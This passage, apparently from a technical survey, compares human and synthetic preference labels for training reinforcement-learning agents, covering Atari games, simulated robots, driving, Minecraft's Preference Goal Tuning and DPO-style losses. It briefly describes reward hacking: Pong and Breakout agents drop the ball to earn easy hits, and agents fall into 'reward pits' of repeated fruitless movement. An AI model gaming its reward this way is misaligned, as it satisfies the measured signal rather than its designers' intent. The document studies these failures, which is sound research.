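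Three runs are also too few to establish the size of the Breakout gap. The standard error is 42.0/√3, or about 24 points, for the reward-trained average and about 6 for the crowd-trained average. The 46-point gap is less than two standard errors of the difference. The reward-trained agent may be far better on this game, or one or two lucky runs may have raised its average.

Which labels scored higher on the robots also depended on the reward model's design. With TD3BC and the simple network, agents trained on crowd labels scored 23 points below those trained on synthetic labels, but with the transformer they scored 8 points above. The reward column for TD3BC needs caution because its averages and standard deviations for the walking robot are identical to IQL's on all three datasets, probably because of a copying error.

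### Judges who coach the agent

Human labels can work better than synthetic ones when people reward useful progress that the environment's reward barely reflects. Christiano and colleagues trained Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right, and human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. Judges had instructions to prefer an upright robot first and to consider speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

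The judges on Ant followed a rule that the researchers had written. The result shows that an instruction in plain language can work better than a hand-written bonus. It doesn't show that the judges knew something the researchers didn't, and a designer could try the same rule in code.

In Enduro, the player earns points by passing other cars. An untrained agent presses buttons at random and hardly ever passes one, so it gets little reward to learn from. People tended to favour clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing. The agent trained on their labels outscored an agent that used the same algorithm with the game's reward, but scored only about as well as DQN, another algorithm that learns from game rewards. Human labels made up for weak exploration here, but a different algorithm could have done so too.

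Ibarz and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic ones on nine games. The two did about equally well on most of them. Human labels were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They did better only on Beam Rider, probably because the judges had rewarded intermediate progress.

In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could therefore gain predicted reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The instructions may have contributed, since the guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for Breakout lists hitting the ball with the paddle first.

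In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches dangerous rooms for treasure. Human judges marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death. The agent became passive because it could avoid dying by doing very little. A penalty for dying might suit someone who wanted a cautious explorer, but it would have to be small enough that exploring was still worthwhile.

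Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call reward pits, places where the agent could collect predicted reward by repeating the same fruitless movement. They had expected the preference to help on games that require a long search. Demonstrations were a better guide because they recorded the whole route.

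Judges had made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. To test the effect of careless answers, the researchers added random errors to synthetic labels. Errors at that rate had little effect on most games but severely reduced performance on Montezuma's Revenge. The low scores on Pong and Breakout therefore probably reflect what the judges wanted from the agent, and extra votes on each pair would not have corrected them.

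A designer who has an environment reward can run the same test. If synthetic labels with realistic errors train a good agent and human labels don't, the instructions are the first thing to check. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both told their judges to consider only what happened in the clip, but judges still rewarded what they thought would help later. A pilot should therefore include pairs of clips in which one shows a promising move and the other an actual success, such as a well-struck ball and a point scored.

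### Early labels and late labels

Metcalf and colleagues studied at which points in training human labels help. They used the crowd's most common answer for each pair of clips as the human label. The table gives each agent's return as a fraction of what a reward-trained agent earned at the same point in training.

| Stage of training | Standing: human / synthetic | Walking: human / synthetic | Running: human / synthetic |
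|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After the first round of labels, agents trained on human labels were ahead of those trained on synthetic labels on all three tasks. But over the whole period in which labels were still arriving, the two groups were almost level. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agents trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead, most of all in standing.

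The walking score of 0.87 after the first round is relative to a reward-trained agent that had also only just begun training, so it doesn't show that an agent with that score could walk. The later scores compare agents with much more training, so they matter more to a designer who wants to improve an agent that already works.

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the agents hadn't yet received any information about their tasks. People and the program judged the same clips of mostly unstructured movement. The crowd's label matched the program's on 75 per cent of pairs for walking, 71 per cent for standing and 58 per cent for running. Running also had the smallest difference in performance despite the lowest agreement, so labels can differ often and still train similar agents.

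Part of the disagreement came from ties. The program always picked a winner, however small the difference in return, while the crowd called some pairs equal. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties explain the early advantage of human labels. The training formula shows how they could. For the cross-entropy loss, the pressure that one label puts on the gap between the two predicted totals is

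$$\text{pressure}=\mu(1)-\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]$$

where μ(1) is 1 if the first clip won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose two clips show a robot flailing on the floor, and the first has a return of 3.02 and the second 3.01. If the reward model predicts equal totals, a tie puts no pressure on them, but a win for the first clip adds a pressure of 0.5 to widen the gap. The reward model then has to find some feature that separates two nearly identical failures, and it may pick an irrelevant one.

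The researchers didn't test this explanation. They could have programmed the synthetic labeler to mark a tie whenever two returns were close, then checked whether the human advantage disappeared. A designer who uses synthetic labels can try such a threshold with almost no extra work.

The late disadvantage is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. That fits the walking task, where the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones less often in the last two rounds. It fits the standing task less well, because that task had the largest gap, 0.61 against 0.96, even though the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones slightly more often towards the end and judges agreed with one another more than before. The judges may have agreed on a posture that the reward doesn't favour, or the reward model may have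 scored later behaviour inaccurately.

The ten runs with human labels were not fully independent, because each drew 100 pairs per round from the same 200. Their spread shows how much the choice of pairs matters, but not how much the result would change with a different crowd of labelers.

The agent that learned to walk from human labels also had a problem that its score of 0.80 does not measure. Images of its gait show both feet off the ground at once, so it was running. For the agent trained to run, it was hard to tell whether both feet ever left the ground.

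A likely reason is that the instructions didn't mention keeping a foot on the ground. Metcalf and colleagues took their description of walking from Christiano and colleagues, who had told judges to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to break ties by the height of its centre. A designer who wants a walk has to say so in the instructions and then watch the trained agent, because the fault may not show in either the labels or the return.

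### Scoring by something other than the training reward

Yuan and colleagues came closer to a neutral comparison in their driving tests by measuring how often the car completed its route successfully rather than how much reward it earned. One agent trained on the hand-written reward with eight factors, and the others trained on synthetic or crowd labels.

| Scenario | Hand-written reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
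|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Turning left at a crossing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Other cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Reward and crowd labels have nearly equal averages across the three scenarios, but crowd labels were much better for the left turn and worse for the other two. In one left turn from the paper, the reward-trained car hit the car ahead without slowing down, while the crowd-trained car stopped, waited and then crossed.

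The reward may be partly responsible for the collision. It adds the distance travelled at each step and subtracts 40 for a crash. In the correct lane, a bonus of 0.3 per step cancels an equal time penalty. If the distance is in metres, a car that drives 100 metres and crashes earns about 60, while a car that stays parked earns nothing. This reward would fail the parked-car test that Knox and colleagues applied to published driving rewards. Nobody has retrained the agent with a larger crash penalty, so the cause remains uncertain.

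Christiano and colleagues used human labels to teach one simulated robot to do backflips and another to run on one leg. They also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, which it did for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers supplied the labels themselves and presented the results as videos. These examples show that labels can teach behaviour for which a reward would be hard to write, but they include no agent trained on a hand-written reward for comparison.

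In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained agents in a simulated house to respond to a person's spoken-style requests, such as putting a roll of tissue in the bathtub. The agents first learned by imitating recordings of people. Human raters then watched videos of agents and people at work and marked moments when whoever was carrying out the request made progress or went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 episodes.

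Two episodes with different requests are hard to compare, so the researchers compared moments within one episode. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the later moment counted as preferred, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned such preferences into a utility U for each point in the episode. The agent's reward was the change in utility:

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

Here x_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t. If the agent picks up the tissue roll and then drops it, utility returns to its starting value, so the gains and losses cancel, as they do with shaping rewards based on Φ.

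Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six tasks, such as lifting an object, naming a colour or putting one object next to another. These agents did well on the six scripted tasks, where a program checked the result, but poorly in 162 situations from real interactions, where people judged the result. In those situations, agents trained on human marks did significantly better than agents that had only imitated people.

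The hand-written rewards covered only six narrow tasks, while the marks covered the full range of people's requests. The poor result may be due as much to the narrow training as to the source of the signal. The human evaluation was also biased towards the agents trained on marks, because it used the kind of judgement they had trained on.

The scripted tasks provide a partial check on that bias. Agents trained on human marks never received the scripted rewards, yet they beat the imitation-only agents on all six tasks. They succeeded about twice as often at placing one object next to another. In live sessions, people gave the agents requests for five minutes and judged each result. The agents succeeded 89 per cent of the time, or about 93 per cent as often as a person in the same role.

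A second round of human feedback improved the agent further. On requests to build a tower, DeepMind's researchers collected marks on the imitation agent, used them to train a better one, then repeated the process on that agent. The agent from the second round scored higher than people did. This suggests that human judgements can remain useful on an agent that already works well, if people also judge whether it succeeds. The result is compatible with the late disadvantage of human feedback in the walker experiment, since DeepMind used far more feedback and let people judge the outcome.

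A designer with the resources to compare the two signals directly should score every agent by both environment reward and independent judges in blind comparisons. If the judges favour one agent 60 to 40 in 100 comparisons, the result is two standard errors from an even split. The comparisons should cover several training runs for each signal, because the designer can't tell from 100 judgements of a single run whether another run would give the same result.

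## Training on the best and worst trajectories

Most of the agents in those experiments learned from a reward model. Zhao and colleagues' agents instead learned from the contrast between their own best and worst attempts, a method the researchers call Preference Goal Tuning. They first posted it in 2024 and tested it mainly in Minecraft.

### One round of Preference Goal Tuning

One of their starting agents is GROOT, which takes a gameplay video as its instruction. It turns the video into a goal vector of 512 numbers, and a network with about 86 million weights picks each action from that vector and what the agent sees. A clip of someone chopping a tree shows the agent roughly what to do, but another clip of the same task can give noticeably better or worse results. Zhao and colleagues freeze the network and search for a better goal vector.

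1. Run the agent with the starting vector and record its attempts. The outline of the method calls for about a hundred, but the settings for the Minecraft experiments list 500.
2. Rank the attempts by return, or ask people to judge them.
3. Keep a group from the top and a group from the bottom, and drop the middle. The paper gives two figures for tasks ranked by reward, 150 attempts per group in one version and 180 in another.
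4. Pair each good attempt with a bad one at random.
5. Adjust the 512 numbers so that the actions in the good attempts become more likely relative to those in the bad ones.
6. Run the agent with the new vector and repeat.

Whichever video it started from, the agent did better after several rounds than it had with the best video a person could pick. Each task has its own goal vector, so learning a new task can't worsen performance on an old one. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the whole network on four tasks in turn, success on a pumpkin task in new surroundings fell from 23.6 per cent just after the agent learned it to 20.4 per cent at the end. With a separate goal vector for the task, the agent's success rate was 25.8 per cent.

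The procedure needs some good attempts to rank. GROOT never succeeded on a task that involved using a trident, so there was nothing to put in the top group. Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 attempts by people and trained the vector to imitate them, and the agent then succeeded occasionally.

### From a ranking to a loss

Step 5 uses a direct preference loss. The usual one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from work on language models. It starts from the aim of raising the expected return without moving far from the original behaviour. If p_g(τ) is the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ with goal vector g, training should maximise

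$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_g}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here p_ref is the distribution of trajectories under the starting vector, KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. If the agent could have any distribution it liked, the best one would be

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the return gives

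$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, so β log Z cancels. Because the remaining score is computed from the agent's own probabilities, the method needs no reward model.

Computing p_g(τ) itself would require knowing how Minecraft responds to every action, because a trajectory's probability includes the environment's part:

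$$p_g(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The starting situation s₀ has probability ρ, the policy π chooses the actions, and P gives the chance of each next situation. But the loss needs only the ratio of p_g to p_ref. Changing the goal vector changes π and leaves ρ and P alone. If a block has a 70 per cent chance of dropping within reach, the factor is 0.7 in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum over actions:

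$$\Delta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g_{\text{ref}})}$$

For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(\tau_w)-\Delta(\tau_l)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the winner's log-ratio is +0.5 and the loser's is −0.3. Multiplying the difference of 0.8 by β = 0.6, the value Zhao and colleagues used in Minecraft, gives 0.48. The predicted chance that the winner is better is then σ(0.48), or 0.62, and the loss is about 0.48. The probability of any single action can change very little. In a 30-second attempt of 600 actions, a log-ratio of 0.5 means that each action became about 0.08 per cent more likely on average.

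The constant cancels only because the loss compares two trajectories. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that a method that learns from trajectories judged one at a time has to estimate the constant. Zhao and colleagues' judges or program only sort attempts into two groups, but they avoid estimating the constant by pairing attempts at random.

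### Where the mathematics is only approximate

The formula for p* treats the agent as if it could choose whole trajectories, including their random outcomes. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that this makes an agent optimistic and risk-seeking when the environment is random. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. With β = 1, the formula weights the safe action by e¹, or 2.7, and the gamble by 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9, or 15.7. If the original agent chose each half the time, the ideal distribution takes the gamble 85 per cent of the time, although the gamble's average return is half that of the safe action. Luck therefore affects the target even though the environment's probabilities cancel from the calculation.

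Text doesn't have this problem, because adding a word to a sentence has only one result. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the trajectory form of the loss step by step for that case. Each trajectory's total still contains a term for the value of its starting situation, and these terms cancel only if both trajectories start from the same situation. In Minecraft, an attempt that starts beside a tree has an advantage over one that starts in a clearing, and the loss attributes the difference to the actions.

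Differences in trajectory length also complicate the derivation in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The method limits how far the agent can change the share of time it spends in each situation and on each action, which adds the same constant to every step. Without discounting, comparing a 40-step winner with a 60-step loser leaves 20 of these constants, which have nothing to do with quality. The method removes them by dividing each trajectory's total by its discounted length. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no loss of this kind optimises the return exactly in a changing environment with many steps.

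The loss also depends only on the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios. Log-ratios of −0.5 and −1.3 give the same loss as +0.5 and −0.3, but with the first pair the agent has become 39 per cent less likely to repeat the winning attempt. The lost probability has gone to behaviour that nobody ranked. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of any term that keeps the total probability fixed. For language models, it proposes a penalty that holds the combined probability of the ranked answers steady. A designer can catch the problem more simply by plotting the winners' log-ratio separately and stopping training if it keeps falling.

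### Copying the best against contrasting it with the worst

A simpler method is to train the agent to imitate only its best attempts. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on collecting obsidian, the agent's success rate fell from 42.0 per cent to 18.2 per cent. Training on the contrast between its best and worst attempts instead raised the rate from 42.0 to 57.2 per cent. They tested the original agent 1,000 times and the contrast-trained one 500 times, so chance in the testing can't explain the difference between them, although repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

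The paper doesn't establish why imitating good attempts failed. One plausible reason is that good and bad attempts at the same task share most of their actions. Imitation makes every action in a good attempt more likely, including the walking, turning and hesitating that also fill the bad ones. Contrasting good attempts with bad ones mostly cancels out the shared actions, so the training signal comes from the differences.

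Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Trial and Error*, using agents built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small language model from 2023. The agents shopped on a simulated website (WebShop), did school science experiments in a text game (ScienceWorld) and carried out household tasks (ALFWorld). They first learned to imitate expert trajectories. In exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), each agent then tried every training task once. Where its reward was lower than the expert's, Song and colleagues paired the two attempts and trained the agent on the pair with the direct preference loss. The alternative added the agent's own successes to the examples it imitated. The table shows average rewards out of 100.

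| Test | Imitating experts | Also imitating its own successes | Contrasting failures with successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

Training on the contrast between the best and worst trajectories scored higher than copying the best ones in every test, though copying lowered scores little, if at all. On ScienceWorld's new variations, the contrast added 12 points and copying added about 1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the reward directly, scored 64.2 on WebShop but only 22.1 on ALFWorld's familiar settings, where the only reward was for finishing the task.

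Song and colleagues got the opposite result when they left out the expert demonstrations. An untrained model scored 17.9 on WebShop. Training it on contrasts between its own attempts lowered the score to 12.5, while training it to copy its best attempts raised the score to 48.4. Copying first and then training on contrasts gave 51.2. A weak agent apparently needs examples of what to do before it can learn from comparisons between its own attempts. For an agent that already works, training on contrasts is the better first choice, but copying is easy enough to test alongside it.

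In Song and colleagues' method, ETO, an expert normally produces the winner in each pair, so the agent may learn to sound like the expert as well as to succeed. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by taking both winners and losers from the same agent. The source of the winners also affects how many rounds of training are useful. ETO improved for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and then declined. On ALFWorld, the second and third rounds left the agent worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the expert examples and training tasks stayed the same. Each round also reset the reference policy to the latest agent, so the penalty for moving away from that policy did not limit the total drift.

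### Gains, new surroundings and a robot arm

Across 17 Minecraft tasks, Preference Goal Tuning raised scores by an average of 72.0 per cent for one starting agent and 81.6 per cent for another. These are relative gains, which are largest where the agent starts near zero. For example, the success rate for making a crafting table in new surroundings tripled, but only from 6.0 to 18.4 per cent.

For six tasks, Zhao and colleagues also trained all of GROOT's weights on good and bad attempts. They tested every version in the training environments and in changed ones. The changes included a different landscape, starting point or tool, and a different position for the object the agent had to use. The wood and mining figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates in per cent.

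| Task | Training surroundings: before / all weights / goal vector | Changed surroundings: before / all weights / goal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting wood | 3.14 / 3.46 / 3.62 | 3.88 / 4.04 / 4.22 |
| Making a stonecutter | 31.0 / 62.2 / 44.6 | 20.0 / 21.2 / 23.4 |
| Exploring a mine | 4.91 / 6.00 / 6.58 | 3.90 / 4.77 / 5.38 |
| Hunting | 31.2 / 39.8 / 39.8 | 20.8 / 21.0 / 21.6 |
| Pumpkin task | 48.3 / 58.4 / 57.8 | 16.6 / 22.2 / 25.8 |
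| Collecting obsidian | 42.0 / 62.2 / 57.2 | 4.2 / 6.0 / 8.2 |

Neither approach was better overall in the training surroundings. In changed surroundings, the goal vector did better on all six tasks, and the paper reports an average lead of 13.4 per cent. If each success rate comes from 500 runs, the 2.2-point lead on obsidian is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the lead on hunting could easily be due to chance. The lead across all six tasks is therefore stronger evidence than the lead on any one of them. Training the goal vector adjusts only 512 numbers, so it probably has less room to memorise the training surroundings.

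Training few parameters doesn't guarantee the best result, though. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights (393,000 here), beat the goal vector on obsidian in both the training surroundings, with 71.2 per cent, and changed ones, with 10.6 per cent. The choice of loss also matters. Zhao and colleagues tried two other preference losses, and one raised the obsidian result to 50.4 per cent while the other lowered it to 34.4 per cent.

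A later version of the paper extends the test to OpenVLA, a model that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction, using the simulated LIBERO-goal tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept only ten good and ten bad attempts per task. On one task the model failed so often that they raised β from 0.3 to 0.5 to steady the training. With ten attempts in a group, a single lucky one is a tenth of the evidence. Using so few attempts would suit a physical robot, where each one takes time and may break something, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the method may still need too many for physical robots.

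### The task that people judged

Labelling the hill-climbing attempts was expensive, so Zhao and colleagues kept 40 good and 40 bad ones, about a quarter as many as when the ranking came from the game. People then compared the trained agents, and the researchers used TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, to convert the comparisons into scores.

| Agent | Training surroundings | Changed surroundings |
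|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 ± 0.89 | 25.1 ± 1.19 |
| All weights trained | 25.4 ± 0.91 | 25.0 ± 1.18 |
| Goal vector trained | 26.0 ± 0.91 | 26.0 ± 1.23 |

The goal vector came first in both, but its lead of 1.2 points over the original agent is smaller than the combined uncertainty of about 1.3. Under TrueSkill's default settings, a lead of that size means people would prefer the trained agent about 58 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be confident of the order.

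This result can't show that human labels train a worse agent than environment reward does, because the task, the number of examples and the measure of success all differ from those in the reward-ranked experiments. A fairer test would use a task with a reward, such as collecting wood, and train two agents on 40 attempts per group, one with attempts ranked by people and the other with attempts ranked by return.

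### What a ranking throws away

Ranking attempts keeps their order but discards how much better one is than another. Suppose attempts can be worth 0, 1 or 10, which a ranking turns into positions 0, 1 and 2. One strategy always earns 1, while another earns 10 in 40 per cent of attempts and 0 otherwise. The second strategy has a higher average value (4 versus 1) but a lower average position (0.8 versus 1).

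| | Always 1 | 40% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average position in the ranking | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of winning a comparison | 60% | 40% |
| True average | 1 | 4 |

Comparisons favour the safe play, although the gamble is worth four times as much. Casper and colleagues use the same numbers to argue that comparisons lead to policies with a high median result instead of a high average. Levine's problem biases training towards gambles instead, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Dropping the middle of the ranking changes the outcome again.

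In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved more generally that no method that trains a language model only on which answer was better can always find the best model available. The difficulty arises when training has to trade one improvement against another. A model that corrects a dangerous medical error but words two other answers slightly worse loses two comparisons out of three. If the correction adds 100 to the model's value and each worse wording subtracts 0.2, the model is still much better overall.

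Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer, and to fit the gap in log-ratios to that amount w:

$$L=\big(\beta\,[\Delta(\tau_w)-\Delta(\tau_l)]-w\big)^2$$

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This shows that the amounts were more than noise, although nobody actually paid them and the test favours the model that had seen amounts. For a $200 comparison of two long transcripts, the extra time would cost at most about $20.

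Environment reward already measures how far apart two trajectories are, so a designer can set w to the difference in return. In the worked pair above, the scaled gap was 0.48. If the winner collected one log more than the loser, the shortfall is 0.52. If it collected five more, the shortfall is 4.52, and the pair pulls almost nine times as hard. Under the ordinary loss, both pairs pull equally. Using these distances makes sense only if the audit of the reward supports them, because an exaggerated reward does more damage when the loss includes them. When people rank the trajectories, the designer may be able to trust only the order.

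### One verdict for every action

A judgment of a whole attempt doesn't show which actions led to it. In the worked pair, the loss pushes the agent toward every action in the winner with the same strength, 0.6 × 0.38, or about 0.23, and away from every action in the loser with equal strength. If the agent chopped five logs and then stared at the sky for ten seconds in the winning attempt, training encourages the staring as much as the chopping.

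Training on many pairs can correct this. If the agent stares at the sky equally often in good and bad attempts, the pushes roughly cancel. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, in theory, the loss can recover how much each step contributed, because the log-ratio at a step corresponds to its reward plus the change in expected future reward. How well this works depends on the amount of data. Suppose a useful habit appears in 50 per cent of good attempts and 40 per cent of bad ones. With 150 attempts per group, the expected difference is 15 attempts, with a standard error of about 8.6. With 40 per group, the expected difference is 4, with a standard error of 4.4, so chance could easily hide the habit's effect. The shortage of human labels also makes it harder to identify which actions deserve credit.

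*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) explicitly assumes that if people prefer one robot trajectory to another, each of its actions is probably better than the other's action at the same step. It trains diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement. The loss compares the two trajectories at every step instead of comparing their totals. After the first step, the trajectories have usually reached different situations, so the loss is no longer comparing two actions that were available in the same situation. The loss is also designed to limit the effect of labels that conflict with the rest, and the paper reports strong results on long manipulation tasks with 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

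Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ETO, which treats a failed attempt as wrong from the first action even if the agent went wrong only halfway through. Shi and colleagues' loss goes further and gives early steps more weight than later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps, the first action counts about 17 times as much as the last. This weighting suits tasks where an early mistake ruins the whole attempt, but not tasks where the agent usually fails at the end.

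Judging individual actions instead of whole trajectories can make the agent worse. Song and colleagues had the agent follow the expert up to a certain step, choose the next action itself and continue, then used the final reward to judge that action. On WebShop, this lowered the average reward from 63.1 to 8.3. With a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the agent reached 62.8, still below the 67.4 from training on whole trajectories. They suspect that one final reward is too unreliable a measure of a single action. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes two more problems with step-by-step methods. Some assume that the expert is always right, which fails when the expert is often wrong, and others can produce too many pairs.

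As a compromise, *SDPO* (2025), a method for conversational agents, compares segments. It finds the turn where a poor conversation went wrong and compares a segment starting there with one of equal length from a better conversation. This avoids penalizing the turns before the mistake, and the equal lengths make the constant cancel. However, the designer needs a reliable way to find the mistake. A person watching a failed Minecraft attempt could mark it in a few seconds, but a return calculated only at the end doesn't show where it happened.

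*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) locates the important choices by collecting several continuations, or branches, from the same situation and labelling each by whether the task eventually succeeded. If the agent goes left and succeeds, then goes right from the same spot and fails, the two attempts differ only from that choice onwards. When several branches succeed, the method trains the agent towards a spread of them, so it keeps more than one way of doing the task. The environment provides the labels, and a simulator that can restore a saved situation makes the branches easy to produce. Human judges would have to assess every branch, which would multiply the cost of labelling.

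## How the selection rule changes what the agent learns

Training an agent on the contrast between its best and worst attempts increases whatever behavior is more common in the best group, whether or not that behavior reflects skill. If the best attempts began nearer to a tree, lasted longer or had better luck, those differences also affect what the agent learns. A designer therefore has to choose how to rank the attempts, which ones to compare and how many to keep.

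### Luck in the top group

Suppose the return of an attempt is the sum of skill, meaning how well the agent acted, and luck, meaning what the environment happened to do. The two vary independently, each along a bell curve, and luck has a variance of 3 while skill has a variance of 1. The return then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Skill accounts for a quarter of the variance, so it also accounts for a quarter of the top group's lead:

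$$\text{return: }1.755\times 2\approx 3.5,\qquad \text{skill: }\frac{1}{1+3}\times 3.5\approx 0.9$$

The other 2.6 units are luck, which the agent can't reproduce by copying the actions.

Researchers found this problem in return-conditioned learning, in which a network learns which actions went with which returns and the user then asks it for a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three actions. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average return is −2.5. In recordings that contain each action equally often, a third of the attempts that returned 1 came from this gamble. A network that imitates those attempts gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022)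 concludes that the approach shows promise mainly where actions have predictable results and the recordings show good play.

Adding the worst attempts gives some protection, because they include gambles that failed. In the earlier example, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. If half of 100 attempts are safe, five gambles win and 45 lose.

| Attempts kept at each end | Gambles among the best | Gambles among the worst |
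|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

An agent that copies the best five attempts learns to always gamble. Contrasting the best five with the worst five teaches it nothing about whether to gamble, because all ten are gambles. Contrasting larger groups teaches it to play safe. But the contrast no longer guards against gambling if the losing gambles rank in the middle, because the method drops the middle attempts. If ten of the safe attempts had been blunders that returned −1, the worst five would all be blunders, and training would favour gambling.

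Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if success is what the designer wants, exactly imitating the successful attempts can't lower the success rate. The improvement depends on how much the agent's choice of action affects its chance of success. An agent that chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time improves from 50 to 68 per cent. If the actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, it improves only to 50.005 per cent.

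The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. That may explain why Zhao and colleagues' obsidian agent got worse when it copied its best attempts, whether they trained only the goal vector or all the weights.

Counting only very high returns as successes, as a designer might do when improvement is slow, can teach an agent to choose options that are worse on average. Russo tests this with 100 options whose returns lie between 0 and 1. One option reliably returns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and tend to return either very little or nearly 1. Suppose the returns of each of the 99 follow the middle distribution shape in the range Russo considers. A success threshold of 0.8 then admits 92 per cent of the reliable option's results and 30 per cent of the others', so copying the successful attempts raises the reliable option's share of choices from 1 to 3 per cent. A threshold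 of 0.99 admits only 1.5 per cent of the reliable option's results and 6.4 per cent of the others', so the reliable option's share falls to about 0.2 per cent.

### Matching starts and averaging runs

The designer can often observe part of the luck, such as where each attempt began. If the starting position accounts for two of the three units of luck variance, ranking each attempt only against others from the same start removes those two units. Running each behaviour several times and ranking the averages also reduces luck, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

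| How the designer picks the top tenth | Lead in return | Lead in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs, all starts together | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Single runs, ranked within each start | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Averages of three runs, all starts together | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Averages of nine runs, all starts together | 2.0 | 1.5 |

What the agent learns depends on how examples are paired as well as how they are ranked. If one member of a pair has a better start, the loss treats any resulting advantage as the effect of the agent's actions, so the designer should draw both members from the same start.

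Repeating a behaviour is harder than repeating a starting point, because many agents choose their actions partly at random. The designer can run the same saved version of the agent several times, or restore a saved game just after an important choice. Neither is possible with existing recordings, so Paster and colleagues instead group attempts that show similar behaviour and assign each attempt its group's average return. They train a network to form the groups, rewarding groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalising those that help predict what the environment does next, since those would sort attempts by luck.

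Paster and colleagues compared grouping with ordinary return conditioning on tasks where the best possible average score is 1. Grouping raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that groups learned this way can still contain information about luck.

### Successes that all began in the same place

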